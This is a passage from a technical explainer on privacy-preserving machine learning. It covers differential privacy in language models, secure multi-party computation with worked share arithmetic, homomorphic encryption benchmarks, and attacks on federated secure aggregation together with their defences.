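Private models also state falsehoods where they lack knowledge, according to Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*. They had models write encyclopaedia articles and used a second model to check each claim against Wikipedia. On scientific topics, 39.5% of claims by the private model VaultGemma passed the check, compared with 50.4% for Gemma 3 and 39.1% for GPT-2. VaultGemma scored about the same as GPT-2 even though it had probably trained on those Wikipedia articles and GPT-2 was too old to have seen them.

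Developers are more likely to use people's private data to fine-tune a model that has already learned the language, and differential privacy reduces accuracy less in that setting. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J-6B on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles. On AI topics too recent for GPT-J's original training, its accuracy was 32.9% before fine-tuning and 37.7% after ordinary fine-tuning. With private fine-tuning, it was 33.8% at ε = 16 and 31.6% at ε = 8, which is no better than before fine-tuning. The usual measure of progress, how well a model predicts text, did not reveal this problem, because the private models often predicted the articles better than the ordinary one but still got more facts wrong.

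In another test, which used invented facts, GPT-2 learned none of them at ε = 13 or below, even when a fact appeared 60 times in each of 15 passes. But the facts made up only 580 sentences per pass. Noise impairs learning most on small datasets, so a model trained on a larger one should need less repetition.

### How far scale and better methods help

In *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models*, McKenna, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained models of 4.5 million to 778 million parameters with many levels of noise, and used the results to predict the best setup for a given budget of computing, privacy and data. The noise-batch ratio, which is the amount of noise divided by the batch size, matters most. For the same computing budget, the best private model is at least ten times smaller than the best ordinary one and trains on far more text. At an ε of 1 to 10, private models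 need between 1,000 and 100,000 tokens per parameter, while ordinary models do well with about 20. VaultGemma trained for 100,000 steps with about 518,000 sequences in each, or about 53,000 tokens per parameter, and its final loss was within 1% of the prediction.

More computing power eventually stops helping, because the noise cannot shrink further without more people or a larger ε. For a fixed number of steps, the noise is roughly proportional to $1/(n\varepsilon)$, where $n$ is the number of people, so halving ε requires about twice as many people for the same accuracy. McKenna and colleagues estimate that training a billion-parameter model optimally would require data from a billion people at ε ≈ 10. Twenty hospitals could not gather that much data, and few organisations other than the largest technology companies could.

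Work since VaultGemma has mostly improved the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into updates. Changing the optimiser doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, because it only processes gradients that already contain the noise. *How Does Muon Work in Private Deep Learning?* (Gaponov, Malinovsky and colleagues, 2026) adapted a newer optimiser called Muon, which matched or beat the older private methods on image classification. On text, Muon did best only with small batches. The best batch size was 10 to 100 times larger with DP than without it, and at that size the older Adam method did better. *Inner Momentum for Differentially Private Muon* (2026) reports a further gain in private fine-tuning at ε = 4, from 63.7 to 65.3 on a standard score for text quality.

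Other work makes better use of the noise or makes good settings easier to find. *DP-SelFT* (2026) describes fine-tuning only the layers where noisy updates help most, and *Lap2* (2026) presents a way to use Laplace noise in large models at ε ≤ 1. In *Towards Hyperparameter Transfer for Differentially Private Optimization*, Wang, Bu and Zhang (2026) worked out how to tune the learning rate on a small private model and transfer it to a wider one. These methods are useful, but they do not show that VaultGemma's gap has closed. The language model in Gaponov and colleagues' tests had only 30 million parameters.

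### Medical models and unequal losses

Mohammadi and colleagues reviewed 74 studies of differential privacy in medical deep learning, published up to March 2025. They found that models for well-structured imaging tasks could keep their performance even under strong privacy, but strict privacy budgets often caused severe performance losses on complex or under-represented kinds of data.

The accuracy losses also differed across demographic groups, in ways that varied with the data and the task, though most of the studies did not check for this. DP-SGD can produce such differences through both clipping and noise. A model tends to fit a small group's patients poorly at first, so their gradients are large and clipping shrinks them more. The same amount of noise also obscures a small group's gradients more. Ten patients with a rare condition can add at most $10C$ to the sum of gradients, while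 1,000 patients with a common condition can add up to $1{,}000C$. Reducing the noise to help patients in small groups would expose them, because their records leak most easily without DP. A hospital should test a private model on each group separately before using it, because good average accuracy can hide poor accuracy for a small group.

### Whether a large ε still protects anyone

Many deep-learning projects accept any ε below 10. Critics can fairly object that this looks like no protection at all, because an attacker who starts from even odds can achieve an accuracy of up to $(e^{\varepsilon} + \delta)/(e^{\varepsilon} + 1)$, which is more than 99.99% at ε = 10.

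That figure is much too pessimistic for training with Gaussian noise. The odds change by a factor as large as $e^{\varepsilon}$ only when the noise lands far out in the tail of the bell curve, which is very rare. Typical results change the odds much less, but a single pair of ε and δ does not show this. A fuller description, called f-DP, gives the lowest rate of missed members that any attacker can achieve at each false-alarm rate.

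*Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) compares the (ε, δ) pair with the full privacy curve for a privately trained image classifier. Based on the (ε, δ) pair alone, an attacker who wrongly flags 10% of the people outside the training data might correctly flag 99.95% of the people in it. The full curve shows that this attacker can correctly flag at most 61%. The paper also warns against comparing values of ε that go with different values of δ, because a system with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ can be more private in every respect than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

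The same approach covers attacks that try to identify a person, infer an attribute or reconstruct a record. *Unifying Re-Identification, Attribute Inference, and Data Reconstruction Risks in Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the state-level results of the 2020 US census, which have ε = 10.6. By the standard analysis, the release could raise an attacker's chance of success by more than 99 percentage points. The paper's bound is 52 points in the worst case, and less than 0.001 points for an attacker trying to infer a disease that affects 1 person in 10,000.

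More exact privacy accounting also improves accuracy. Kulynych and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 to tell positive film reviews from negative ones, and allowed the risk of reconstruction to rise by at most 15 points. With an older analysis, they had to add so much noise that the model scored 52%, barely better than chance. With their own analysis, they could add less noise under the same limit, and the model scored 70%.

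To test the accountants' bounds, an auditor plants a chosen record, trains with and without it, and measures how well an attack can tell the difference. Gomez and colleagues report that the best attacks come close to the bounds when the auditor can choose the entire dataset, even an unrealistic one, so the bounds are about right for the worst case. Realistic attacks are weaker, and Kulynych and colleagues cite experiments in which even an ε above 10 prevented practical reconstruction.

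This defence of large ε values does not apply to local DP with randomised response, where every report changes the odds by the full factor of e^ε. At ε = 8, a phone would send its owner's true answer 99.97% of the time. The defence also does not apply to a user who contributes thousands of messages to a model that protects only single records.

DP-SGD also needs a minimum amount of noise. Ertan and van Dijk proved that if training makes one pass over the data in 1,000 steps with a noise multiplier below 0.27, some attacker's hit rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by about 45 percentage points. In their experiments, even this minimum noise reduced accuracy substantially. The proof assumes an attacker who sees every noisy update, which is realistic in federated learning because participants see the model change in every round. If participants see only the finished model, as may happen in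 outsourced learning, the standard accounting probably overstates the risk.

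## What does secure multi-party computation guarantee, and how much time does it cost?

If the twenty hospitals all trusted one notary, they could hand over their records, and the notary could train the model, return it and destroy everything else. MPC replaces the notary with messages between computers and guarantees that no party learns more than the notary would have told it.

### How cryptographers define the guarantee

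Colluding parties may try to learn about other parties' data from everything they see during the calculation, including every message they receive. Formally, the protocol is secure if a program given only the group's own inputs and official results could produce a fake record of what the group sees that nobody can tell from the real one. The messages then reveal nothing about anyone else's data beyond what those inputs and results already reveal, because the program could imitate the messages without having that data.

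The guarantee therefore depends on what the notary may reveal. *VeilTune* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) showed this for protocols that let a company fine-tune an adapter, a small set of added parameters, on someone else's data. Some earlier protocols kept the adapter secret but showed the data owner intermediate results of each training step, which their security proofs allowed. From a single step on 32 texts, the data owner could build a copy that agreed with the company's adapter on 99.2% of test texts. A model that the data owner trained alone agreed on at most 92.2%. Under VeilTune's stricter rules, the company receives the finished adapter and the data owner receives nothing, although both know the length of each training text.

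### Adding and multiplying hidden numbers

Suppose two servers work on the record of the patient with two illnesses who stayed five days. To keep the numbers small, let all arithmetic keep only the last two digits, so that 102 becomes 2. (Real systems usually keep 64 binary digits.)

To hide the 2, the hospital picks a random number, 62, for server 1 and sends 40 to server 2, because 62 + 40 = 102. It splits the 5 into 18 and 87 in the same way. Server 1 learns nothing from its 62 because that number was equally likely whatever the secret was.

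The servers can add two secrets without exchanging messages. Working modulo 100, server 1 adds its shares, 62 and 18, to get 80, and server 2 adds its shares, 40 and 87, to get 27. These results add up to 107, which is 7 modulo 100. The servers can also multiply a secret by a public number without exchanging messages.

Multiplying two secrets is harder, because the product (62 + 40)(18 + 87) contains terms such as 62 × 87 that combine one server's share with the other's. The usual solution is a Beaver triple, which consists of two random numbers $a$ and $b$ and their product $c$. The servers hold all three only as shares. They compute $d = x - a$ and $e = y - b$ and reveal these two results to each other. Neither server knows $a$ or $b$, so $d$ and $e$ look random. The product they want is

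$$xy = (d + a)(e + b) = c + db + ea + de$$

Because $d$ and $e$ are now public, each server can compute its share of the first three terms alone. Server 1 also adds $de$.

| Value | Server 1 | Server 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x$, illnesses | 62 | 40 | 2 |
| $y$, days | 18 | 87 | 5 |
| $a$ | 70 | 53 | 23 |
| $b$ | 9 | 32 | 41 |
| $c = ab$ | 34 | 9 | 43 |
| $d = x - a$, revealed | 92 | 87 | 79 |
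| $e = y - b$, revealed | 9 | 55 | 64 |
| $xy$ | 81 | 29 | 10 |

In the last row, server 1 computes 34 + 79 × 9 + 64 × 70 + 79 × 64 = 10,281, which is 81 modulo 100. Server 2 computes 9 + 79 × 32 + 64 × 53 = 5,929, which reduces to 29. The two results add up to 110, which reduces to 10, the product of 2 and 5.

Each triple works for only one multiplication. If the servers reused $a$ for a second secret, they could subtract one revealed value from the other to get the difference between the two secrets. *CRYPTEN*, by Knott, Venkataraman and colleagues, describes a software framework that builds entire neural networks from addition and multiplication. The hospitals' one-parameter model also needs only these operations, since its gradient is $2(wx - y)x$. Secure aggregation is much faster than training on shares because it needs only addition.

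### Sharing with a threshold

With additive shares, the data are lost if a single server loses its share. Shamir sharing avoids this by hiding the secret in a curve. To share the number 5 among three servers, the hospital picks a random straight line whose value at zero is 5, such as $5 + 4u$, and gives each server one point on it. This time all values are remainders after division by 11, so the values at 1, 2 and 3 are 9, 2 and 6.

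Any two servers can rebuild the line and find the secret, which is the line's value at zero. From the first point to the second, the value changes by 2 − 9 = −7, which is 4 modulo 11, so the secret is 9 − 4 = 5. One server alone cannot find the secret, because for every possible secret there is a line that passes through that server's point.

For a collusion threshold of $t$, the hospital uses a curve of degree $t$, and any $t + 1$ servers can rebuild the secret. The servers can add two secrets by adding their points. If they multiply their points, they get a curve of degree $2t$, which takes $2t + 1$ servers to determine, and they then need a round of messages to reduce the degree to $t$. Multiplication therefore requires that fewer than half of the servers collude. If each of the twenty hospitals ran its own server, the threshold could be at most nine.

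Systems with three servers often use a simpler scheme called replicated sharing, which splits the secret into three additive pieces and gives each server two of them, so any two servers together have all three. For larger groups, packed sharing puts several secrets into one curve, which cuts the number of messages but requires more servers to reach the same threshold. *High-Throughput and Scalable Secure Inference Protocols for Deep Learning* (2026) uses packing to run trained models, and Zhou (2026), in *Scalable Privacy-Preserving Neural Network Training over Z2k*, uses a denser form of it for training.

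### Why fractions and comparisons are expensive

Shares are whole numbers, but models work with fractions. MPC systems therefore use fixed-point numbers, multiplying every value by a constant, such as 2¹⁶, and rounding the result. A product of two such values contains the constant twice, so the servers must cut off the extra digits after every multiplication. They can do this without exchanging messages if each server shortens its own share, but occasionally the shortened shares add up to a result that is wrong by an enormous amount.

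Xie and colleagues put the chance of this error at about $|x|$ in two billion for a product of value $x$. That is very small, but a training step shortens millions of numbers, and one bad number can ruin the run. In one of their tasks, accuracy stayed close to random guessing at 52.7% when they let the errors through, but reached 65.7% when they did not. VeilTune has the servers check, on shares, whether any entry of the gradient is larger than 10. If so, they multiply the whole update by a secret zero, and neither side learns that they skipped the step. The servers skipped about 10% of steps with the shortest texts and half with the longest, but this changed accuracy by less than 0.3 points.

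Comparisons take longer. Suppose that 50 to 99 stand for the negative numbers, so that 97 means −3. The servers could hold 3 as 62 and 41, and −3 as 62 and 35. Server 1 has 62 in both cases, so it cannot determine the sign from its share. To find the sign, each server splits every binary digit of its share into two new shares, one for each server. The servers then add the two binary numbers under MPC, carrying from one digit to the next, and keep the top digit, which gives the sign. Every carry requires multiplying secret digits, and later carries depend on earlier ones, so the servers have to exchange messages several times in a row.

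A neural network needs many of these comparisons. ReLU, a common activation function that replaces negative numbers with zero, needs one per neuron. Softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities, needs several to find the largest score. It also needs exponentials and a division, which the servers approximate by repeated multiplication. Clipping each example's gradient, as DP-SGD requires, adds more operations of the same kind.

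*SecureRouter* (Zhang, Zheng and Lou, 2026) cites earlier work in which such non-linear functions took more than 77% of the time to run a language model under MPC. The running time of BERT-Base, a text model with 110 million parameters, rose from under one second to more than 60 under MPC. The proportion depends on what is kept secret. In *LRD-MPC* (Tang, Wang and Annavaram, 2026), the model's weights were secret as well as the input, and matrix products took 36% to 51% of the running time. In VeilTune the base model is public, so most matrix products need no messages, and matrix products account for only 9% of the traffic.

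Each exchange of messages takes longer when the parties are farther apart. Tang and colleagues measured a delay of almost 35 milliseconds between Southern California and Seattle. VeilTune's redesigned functions need 457 fewer rounds of messages per training step, which saves about 18 seconds on a link with a 40-millisecond round trip.

### Preparing before the data arrive

Beaver triples don't depend on the data, so a system can generate them in advance, during the offline phase. The online phase starts when the data arrive. Many published timings cover only the online phase, so they understate the total time.

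CRYPTEN and VeilTune get their triples from a dealer, another party that sends out random numbers and never receives any data. But the dealer knows $a$ and both servers see $x - a$, so a dealer who colludes with either server can work out every secret. Servers can make triples without a dealer, but this requires heavier cryptography and takes longer.

Function secret sharing moves more of the work offline. The dealer splits a function, such as a comparison, into two keys. Each server applies its key to a masked value and gets a share of the answer with very few messages. The keys are large, though, and the servers can use each one only once.

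### Servers that cheat and results that never arrive

Cryptographers call an honest-but-curious server semi-honest. A malicious server may send false numbers or stop halfway. Protocols also differ in how many servers must be honest. Some assume an honest majority, while others work in the dishonest-majority setting and stay private as long as one server is honest. CRYPTEN works in the dishonest-majority setting but assumes semi-honest servers.

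In the Shamir example, if server 2 reports a 7 instead of its 2, the three points no longer lie on one line, so the other servers can detect that a value is false. They cannot tell which one, because any two of the three points form a line. With a fourth server, they could identify the dishonest server, because the three honest points would lie on one line and the false point would not. Protocols can also guarantee a result with three servers when one is dishonest, but they need time-consuming proofs that every share is genuine.

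With a dishonest majority, no protocol can guarantee in general that the honest parties get a result. To finish without the dishonest parties, the honest minority would have to compute the result from its own shares, but then a dishonest group of the same size could read everyone's data. A dishonest party may even stop after seeing the result, so that nobody else gets it. Some protocols can at least identify the party that stopped, which would let a blockchain take that party's stake.

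| Setting | The data stay private if | Is a result guaranteed? | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-honest, honest majority | Fewer than half of the servers collude | Yes, if all the servers keep running | Lowest |
| Semi-honest, dishonest majority | At least one server does not collude | Yes, if all the servers keep running | A trusted dealer, or heavy cryptography in its place |
| Malicious, honest majority | Fewer than half of the servers cheat | It can be, but faster protocols stop when they detect cheating | About 2 to 8 times the semi-honest cost in one system |
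| Malicious, dishonest majority | At least one server is honest | No | Highest |

The factor of 2 to 8 comes from *MOZAIK* (Van Kenhove, Pohle and colleagues, 2026), which presents a platform that checks heartbeats from wearable sensors for abnormalities. Three servers run a small neural network under replicated sharing, and they stop if a check fails. The network classified 96% of heartbeats correctly, with or without MPC. The times below are in seconds and include the offline phase.

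| Heartbeats in the batch | Readable data | MPC, semi-honest | MPC, malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0006 | 0.082 | 0.153 |
| 128 | 0.001 | 0.627 | 4.15 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 41.4 | 321 |

For the largest batch, computing with malicious security was about 64,000 times slower than computing on readable data. This somewhat overstates the slowdown from MPC, because the readable version ran on a laptop's GPU, while the MPC servers had four processor cores each. Most of the time added by malicious security was in the offline phase, which took 250 seconds, compared with 7 for semi-honest security. The online phase only doubled, from 34 to 71 seconds. A system that is idle overnight could therefore run the offline phase then and offer malicious security during the day with about twice the semi-honest delay.

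### Homomorphic encryption, with one server

With homomorphic encryption, a single server computes on encrypted numbers without the key. When it adds or multiplies two encrypted numbers, it gets the encrypted sum or product. Each operation makes the encrypted number a little less precise, so the server eventually has to refresh it with a slow procedure called bootstrapping. The schemes common in machine learning can only add and multiply, so developers replace functions such as ReLU with polynomial approximations.

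The data owner doesn't have to assume that several servers will refuse to collude. That suits one hospital that rents a computer. Twenty hospitals would have to decide who keeps the key, because the keyholder and the server could together read everything. The hospitals could split the key among themselves, but security would then depend again on the number of colluding parties staying below a threshold.

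Encrypted data also take up a lot of space. Van Kenhove and colleagues ran their heartbeat network this way as well. Each encrypted heartbeat took up 57 megabytes, compared with 1.5 kilobytes for the MPC version, and each user needed 26 gigabytes of additional keys. Processing one heartbeat took 40 seconds, about half of it spent loading keys from disk.

### A comparison on the same hardware

*Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) compares homomorphic encryption with two families of two-server MPC, all run on the same type of GPU. One family converts shares to binary digits for every comparison, and the other uses function secret sharing. The task was inference (running a trained model) with ResNet image classifiers and BERT text models. The paper estimates network time from the number and size of the messages.

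The table shows how many seconds one query takes. The local link carries 1 gigabyte a second with almost no delay. The wide-area link carries 70 megabytes a second with a 70-millisecond round trip.

| Model and parameters | Link | Share conversion, in total | Function sharing, online only | Function sharing, in total | Homomorphic encryption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 0.27 million | Local | 0.074 | 0.024 | 0.21 | 1.7 |
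| ResNet-20 | Wide-area | 14 | 7.0 | 9.4 | 1.7 |
| ResNet-50, 25.6 million | Local | 2.5 | 1.0 | 15 | 164 (estimate) |
| ResNet-50 | Wide-area | 59 | 18 | 168 | 164 (estimate) |
| BERT-Tiny, 4.4 million | Local | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.84 | 4.0 |
| BERT-Tiny | Wide-area | 33 | 6.0 | 12 | 4.0 |
| BERT-Base, 110 million | Local | 9.1 | 2.3 | 24 | 149 (estimate) |
| BERT-Base | Wide-area | 243 | 47 | 301 | 149 (estimate) |

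MPC is by far the fastest method on the local link. But two servers in the same building often belong to the same company, in which case their promise not to collude offers little protection. Huang and colleagues therefore treat the wide-area figures as the realistic ones. In the wide-area setting, homomorphic encryption is the fastest method for both small models, while function sharing is the fastest for the larger ones if its keys are prepared in advance.

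Timings for single queries overstate how long MPC would take per example in training, where the servers process whole batches and wait for the network once per batch. With 128 queries at a time on the same wide-area link, share conversion took about 59 seconds per BERT-Base query instead of 243, and homomorphic encryption took about 143. On a faster wide-area link of 1 gigabyte a second, share conversion took about 7 seconds.

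The methods rank differently by price than by speed. One BERT-Base query uses up about 17 gigabytes of function-sharing keys. At the Amazon prices used by Huang and colleagues, transferring that much data costs about 34 cents, while the 149 seconds of GPU server time needed for homomorphic encryption cost about 15 cents. Share conversion sends less data than function sharing and was often cheaper, and it was sometimes the cheapest of the three. A company can hide the delay from users by preparing its keys overnight, but it still pays to transfer the data.

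Share conversion also used the least energy, and homomorphic encryption used the most in nearly every setting. With the small models, servers running share conversion wasted up to nearly half of their energy waiting for messages. These figures exclude the energy used by network equipment.

Memory limits can prevent some of these systems from running. Homomorphic encryption would need an estimated 112 gigabytes of GPU memory for the largest layer of BERT-Base, far more than the test machine had, so its times for the two larger models are estimates. Share conversion needed 4 gigabytes.

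Huang and colleagues expect processors to improve faster than long-distance networks, which would gradually favour homomorphic encryption. MPC can also run much faster on models designed for it. *GPU-Accelerated Secure Inference for Drug–Target Interaction Prediction* (2026) describes the winning entry in a competition to predict how a secret drug interacts with a public protein. Most of the model's complexity was in the part that handles the public protein, and two servers needed less than 10 milliseconds per prediction. Training offers fewer such shortcuts, because the private records affect every gradient.

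### Training on data nobody can read

Training small models under MPC is already practical. *Privacy-Preserving Detection of Rare Disease-Associated Cell Subsets via Secure Multi-Party Computation* (2026) describes three servers that train a neural network on measurements of patients' cells. Twenty passes over the data took about 20 minutes at a network speed of 5 gigabits a second, and about 45 minutes at 1 gigabit a second. In a related task, the model estimated the percentage of leukaemia cells in a sample with an average error of 1.0 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for a model trained on readable data.

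Language models are far more demanding. *SecP-Tuning* (2025) reports that one training step on all of RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer language model, took about 10 minutes and 970 gigabytes of traffic with 512-token texts, even on a local network. Working backwards through the model and updating the parameters took 73% of the time. SecP-Tuning avoids both by trying many small changes to a prompt and keeping those that help, which made it about 12 times faster than training the whole model. However, the data owner sees the model's scores after each trial, and Xie and colleagues' copying attack uses such scores.

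VeilTune keeps the backward pass but shortens it by training an adapter in only the last eight layers of RoBERTa-large. The data owner runs the public layers below them on their own computer. Because the base model stays fixed and public, the backward pass adds only about one seventh to the time of the forward pass. VeilTune was tested on telling positive film reviews from negative ones, using 32 example sentences from the data owner and 150 training steps. It reached 86.4% accuracy, compared with 86.7% for the same training on readable data. On three other tasks it lost 0.6 to 1.7 points.

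| Method | Time on a local network | Traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Training the whole model under MPC | 65.9 hours | 67.4 terabytes |
| SecP-Tuning | 8.8 hours | 14.2 terabytes |
| VeilTune | 2.5 hours | 3.9 terabytes per party |

The first two rows come from earlier tests on other hardware, so the ratios are approximate. VeilTune took 27.7 hours between two distant organisations connected at 200 megabits a second. VeilTune also assumes semi-honest parties and an honest dealer, and these figures exclude the dealer's offline work. If malicious security slowed training as much as it slowed MOZAIK's largest batch, the 27.7-hour run would take about nine days.

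Across the tasks, VeilTune needed about 40 megabytes of traffic per party and about one second on the slow link for each token that passed through a training step. At that rate, a single pass over a million tokens of doctors' notes would take about 11 days between distant hospitals, or about a day on a fast local network. That is tolerable for training a small adapter but far too slow for training a language model from scratch, which takes billions of tokens.

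Training under homomorphic encryption is at an earlier stage. *GPU-Accelerated Non-Interactive Encrypted Neural Network Training with Batched Diagonal Packing* (Mihara, 2026) trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images. The training data, labels and model stayed encrypted throughout, and the server ran the training without help from the data owner. Ten passes over 4,800 images took 2,967 seconds, or about 49 minutes, on one consumer GPU. The network classified 90.35% of the test images correctly, compared with 90.41% for an identical network trained on unencrypted data.

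Encryption therefore barely reduced accuracy, although Mihara ran the full experiment from only one starting point. The experiment was tiny, with 196-pixel images and a network of about 6,800 weights that an ordinary laptop can train in seconds without encryption. Encrypted training is quickly getting faster, however. The same training had previously taken almost 41 hours on a conventional processor.

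Larger models are possible if the data owner takes part. Frery, Bredehoft and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a Llama model with a billion parameters in *Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption*. Remote machines did most of the computing, using encrypted data, and the data owner directed the training from a modest computer. All five researchers work at Zama, a company that develops homomorphic encryption.

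### What a correct result can reveal

Neither MPC nor homomorphic encryption provides output privacy. Mihara acknowledges this for encrypted training, and Xie and colleagues exclude attacks that need only the finished adapter.

Even a simple sum can expose its inputs. If two hospitals use MPC to add up their cases of a rare disease and get 7, the hospital with 2 cases knows that the other has 5. A single total from twenty hospitals reveals less about each one. But if one hospital leaves and the other nineteen repeat the calculation with the same counts, anyone who sees both totals can subtract one from the other to get the missing hospital's exact number.

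## How are the two combined, and who adds the noise?

A system that combines MPC with DP must add noise to the result before anyone reads it. The aim is to match the accuracy of central DP without a trusted centre. For the survey of 10,000 phone users, that would mean a standard error of 1.4 people instead of the 96 under local DP. Pentyala (2025), in *Enhancing Privacy in AI*, calls this approach "DP-in-MPC" and applies it to logistic regression and synthetic data generation.

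In federated learning, users clip their own gradients, so the cryptography only has to protect the sum and the noise. In outsourced learning, the servers also have to draw the batches and clip the gradients on shares, but they don't always do so. In their test of outsourced training, Capano and colleagues let one server draw the batches, so that server could see which records each step used. Random sampling then no longer reduces the privacy loss against that server.

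Ordinary DP holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power, but such an attacker could break the cryptography and read the data it protects. Most combined systems therefore offer computational DP, which protects only against attackers with realistic computing power. Its δ includes the tiny chance that such an attacker breaks the cryptography.

### Adding up updates behind masks

Federated systems most often hide updates with pairwise masks. *Practical Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Bonawitz, Ivanov and colleagues, 2017) developed this method into a protocol for mobile phones. Suppose hospitals A, B and C have updates of 5, 8 and 4, and all arithmetic again keeps only the last two digits. Each pair of hospitals agrees on a secret random number, the mask. One hospital in the pair adds it to its update and the other subtracts it.

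| Hospital | Update | Masks | Number sent to the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +62 (with B), +35 (with C) | 2 |
| B | 8 | −62 (with A), +81 (with C) | 27 |
| C | 4 | −35 (with A), −81 (with B) | 88 |
| Sum | 17 | 0 | 17 |

Each number sent looks random to the server. The three add up to 117, which is 17 modulo 100, because each mask is added once and subtracted once.

A real update has millions of entries and needs a mask for each, so each pair of phones agrees on a short random seed, which both expand into the same list of masks. The messages stay about as large as the model, but the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of phones, and 1,000 phones would form 499,500 pairs. In later versions, each phone shares masks with only a small group of neighbours, and the size of this group grows with the logarithm of the number of phones.

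Phones often lose their connection during a round. If C drops out before sending anything, the server receives 2 and 27, which add up to 29, while the updates of A and B add up to 13. The extra 16 is what remains of the masks 35 and 81, which C's masked update would have cancelled. To prepare for this, every participant splits the key that generates its masks into secret shares and gives them to the others before the round. A and B can then send the server their shares of C's key. The server rebuilds the key, recomputes the two masks and subtracts them.

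This repair would expose C's update if C's message were late rather than lost. The server now knows C's masks, so it can add 35 and 81 back to the late 88 and get C's update, 4. A dishonest server could do the same by falsely reporting that C had dropped out. As *LightSecAgg* (2021) explains, the standard protocol prevents this by having each participant add a private mask as well. If C's private mask is 19, C sends 7 instead of 88. Adding 35 and 81 back to the 7 gives the server only 23, which is C's update plus the private mask that the server doesn't know.

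Participants also secret-share their private masks, because the server has to remove the masks of everyone who stayed. The others release their shares of a participant's private mask if it stayed, or of its pairwise key if it dropped out, but never both. The round fails if too few participants remain to rebuild these values.

### A server that sends different models

Bonawitz and colleagues proved their protocol secure even against a malicious server that colludes with just under a third of the users. The proof covers the summation and assumes that the server cannot influence the inputs. In federated learning the server can influence them, because it sends out the model from which the users compute their updates.

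Pasquini and colleagues used this to isolate a single user's update. To get A's update, the server would proceed as follows.

1. It sends the real model to A, and sends B and C an altered model in which every neuron is switched off.
2. B and C train as usual, but their gradients are zero whatever their data.
3. The masks cancel as they should, and the sum is 5 + 0 + 0, which is A's update.

The server can easily switch neurons off in networks that use ReLU. If it sets a layer's weights to zero and its biases below zero, the layer outputs zero for every record. Small changes to the weights leave the output at zero, so the gradient is zero too. The attack takes one round and works equally well with millions of users. If users send back updated parameters instead of gradients, the server subtracts the copies of the altered model that it sent out. It can then try gradient inversion on A's update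 as if nobody had used secure aggregation.

B and C could notice that their gradients are entirely zero. If their software then refused to continue, too few users would remain for the server to unmask A's update. Pasquini and colleagues therefore also built an attack that is harder to notice. It uses only two of the model's parameters to test whether a chosen photograph is in A's batch. In the models for B and C, the gradient for these two parameters is always zero. The server has trained A's model so that the gradient for them is nonzero only if the photograph, or one very like it, is in the batch. The server then checks whether the two corresponding entries of the sum are nonzero.

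In tests on image classifiers, this attack detected every photograph that was in the batch, and its overall accuracy was about 99% for batches of up to 128. The altered models hardly differ from unaltered ones, whose gradients also contain many zeros, so B and C have little evidence of the attack.

Users can defend themselves directly by checking that they all hold the same model. Each user can sign a short fingerprint of the model it received, and all of them stop if any two fingerprints differ. The fingerprints must be signed because they pass through the server, which could otherwise replace them. This check adds a round of communication during which every phone must stay online.

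Pasquini and colleagues also propose a version without the additional round, in which users compute their masks from both the shared seed and the model they receive. If A's model differs from B's, their masks no longer cancel, and the server gets a random number instead of the sum. Both defences need a trustworthy directory of the users' public keys, because otherwise the server could make up B and C and learn A's contribution without having to deceive any other users.

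Newer protocols include such checks. In *Setup Once, Secure Always* (2025), users receive authentication codes for the model from several intermediate servers and stop if the codes differ. In *NOMAI* (2026), the model itself is secret, and committees hold it only as shares. Before each round, the committees use MPC to compute the differences between their versions and continue only if the differences are zero.

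A server can still pass these checks by sending everyone the same altered model, as *Per-element Secure Aggregation against Data Reconstruction Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) points out. That paper's protocol releases an entry of the sum only if enough users contributed to it. Consistency checks also don't suit systems that let users train on different versions of the model to avoid waiting for slow phones. Pasquini and colleagues considered it an open problem to defend those systems efficiently.

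Noise limits the damage from all these attacks if it is added before the updates reach the server. A malicious server that is supposed to add the noise can leave it out. If every user adds a share of the noise instead, B and C's empty updates still carry their shares, so the server sees A's update with the full amount of noise. The DP guarantee still holds because it already allows for an attacker who knows everybody else's data. But the server learns whose update it is, which secure aggregation should have hidden.

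### Three sources of noise

Capano and colleagues reviewed 22 systems that combine cryptography with differential privacy. Seventeen use partial noise, four use jointly sampled noise, and one uses a semi-trusted server.

| Arrangement | Who draws the noise | Who could subtract it | Total variance, if the target is σ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial noise | Every user or every server draws a share | Colluding parties can subtract their own shares | σ² × n/(n − t) |
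| Semi-trusted server | One party draws all of it | That party, if it ever sees the noisy result | σ² |
| Jointly sampled noise | The servers together, under MPC | Nobody, unless more than t servers collude | σ² |

Partial noise is popular because it takes almost no computation. The variances of independent noise sources add, so 100 users can each add Gaussian noise with a hundredth of the target variance. One user's share is too small to protect that user's update, but secure aggregation reveals only the sum, which has noise of the full target variance. Partial noise is also the only arrangement that works with pairwise masks, because the server can read the sum as soon as the masks cancel, so the noise must already be in it.

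A semi-trusted server draws the noise once, without any special protocol. Suppose two servers hold the hospitals' total of 17 as the shares 62 and 55, which add up to 17 modulo 100. Server 2 draws noise of 3 and adds it to its own share, which becomes 58. The shares now add up to 20 modulo 100, and server 1 does not know the noise. But if server 2 sees the 20, it can subtract its 3 and recover the exact total. In general, the party that draws the noise must not see the noisy result. This method therefore suits a model that the hospitals keep to themselves, because the guarantee no longer holds against server 2 if they publish the model.

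The one system in the review that uses this arrangement hides which noise value it used. The server prepares an encrypted list of candidate values, several servers shuffle it, and they use whichever value comes first. The chance of guessing that value is one in the length of the list, so for a chance of one in 100,000, the servers would have to encrypt and shuffle 100,000 values, which is too much work to repeat at every training step.

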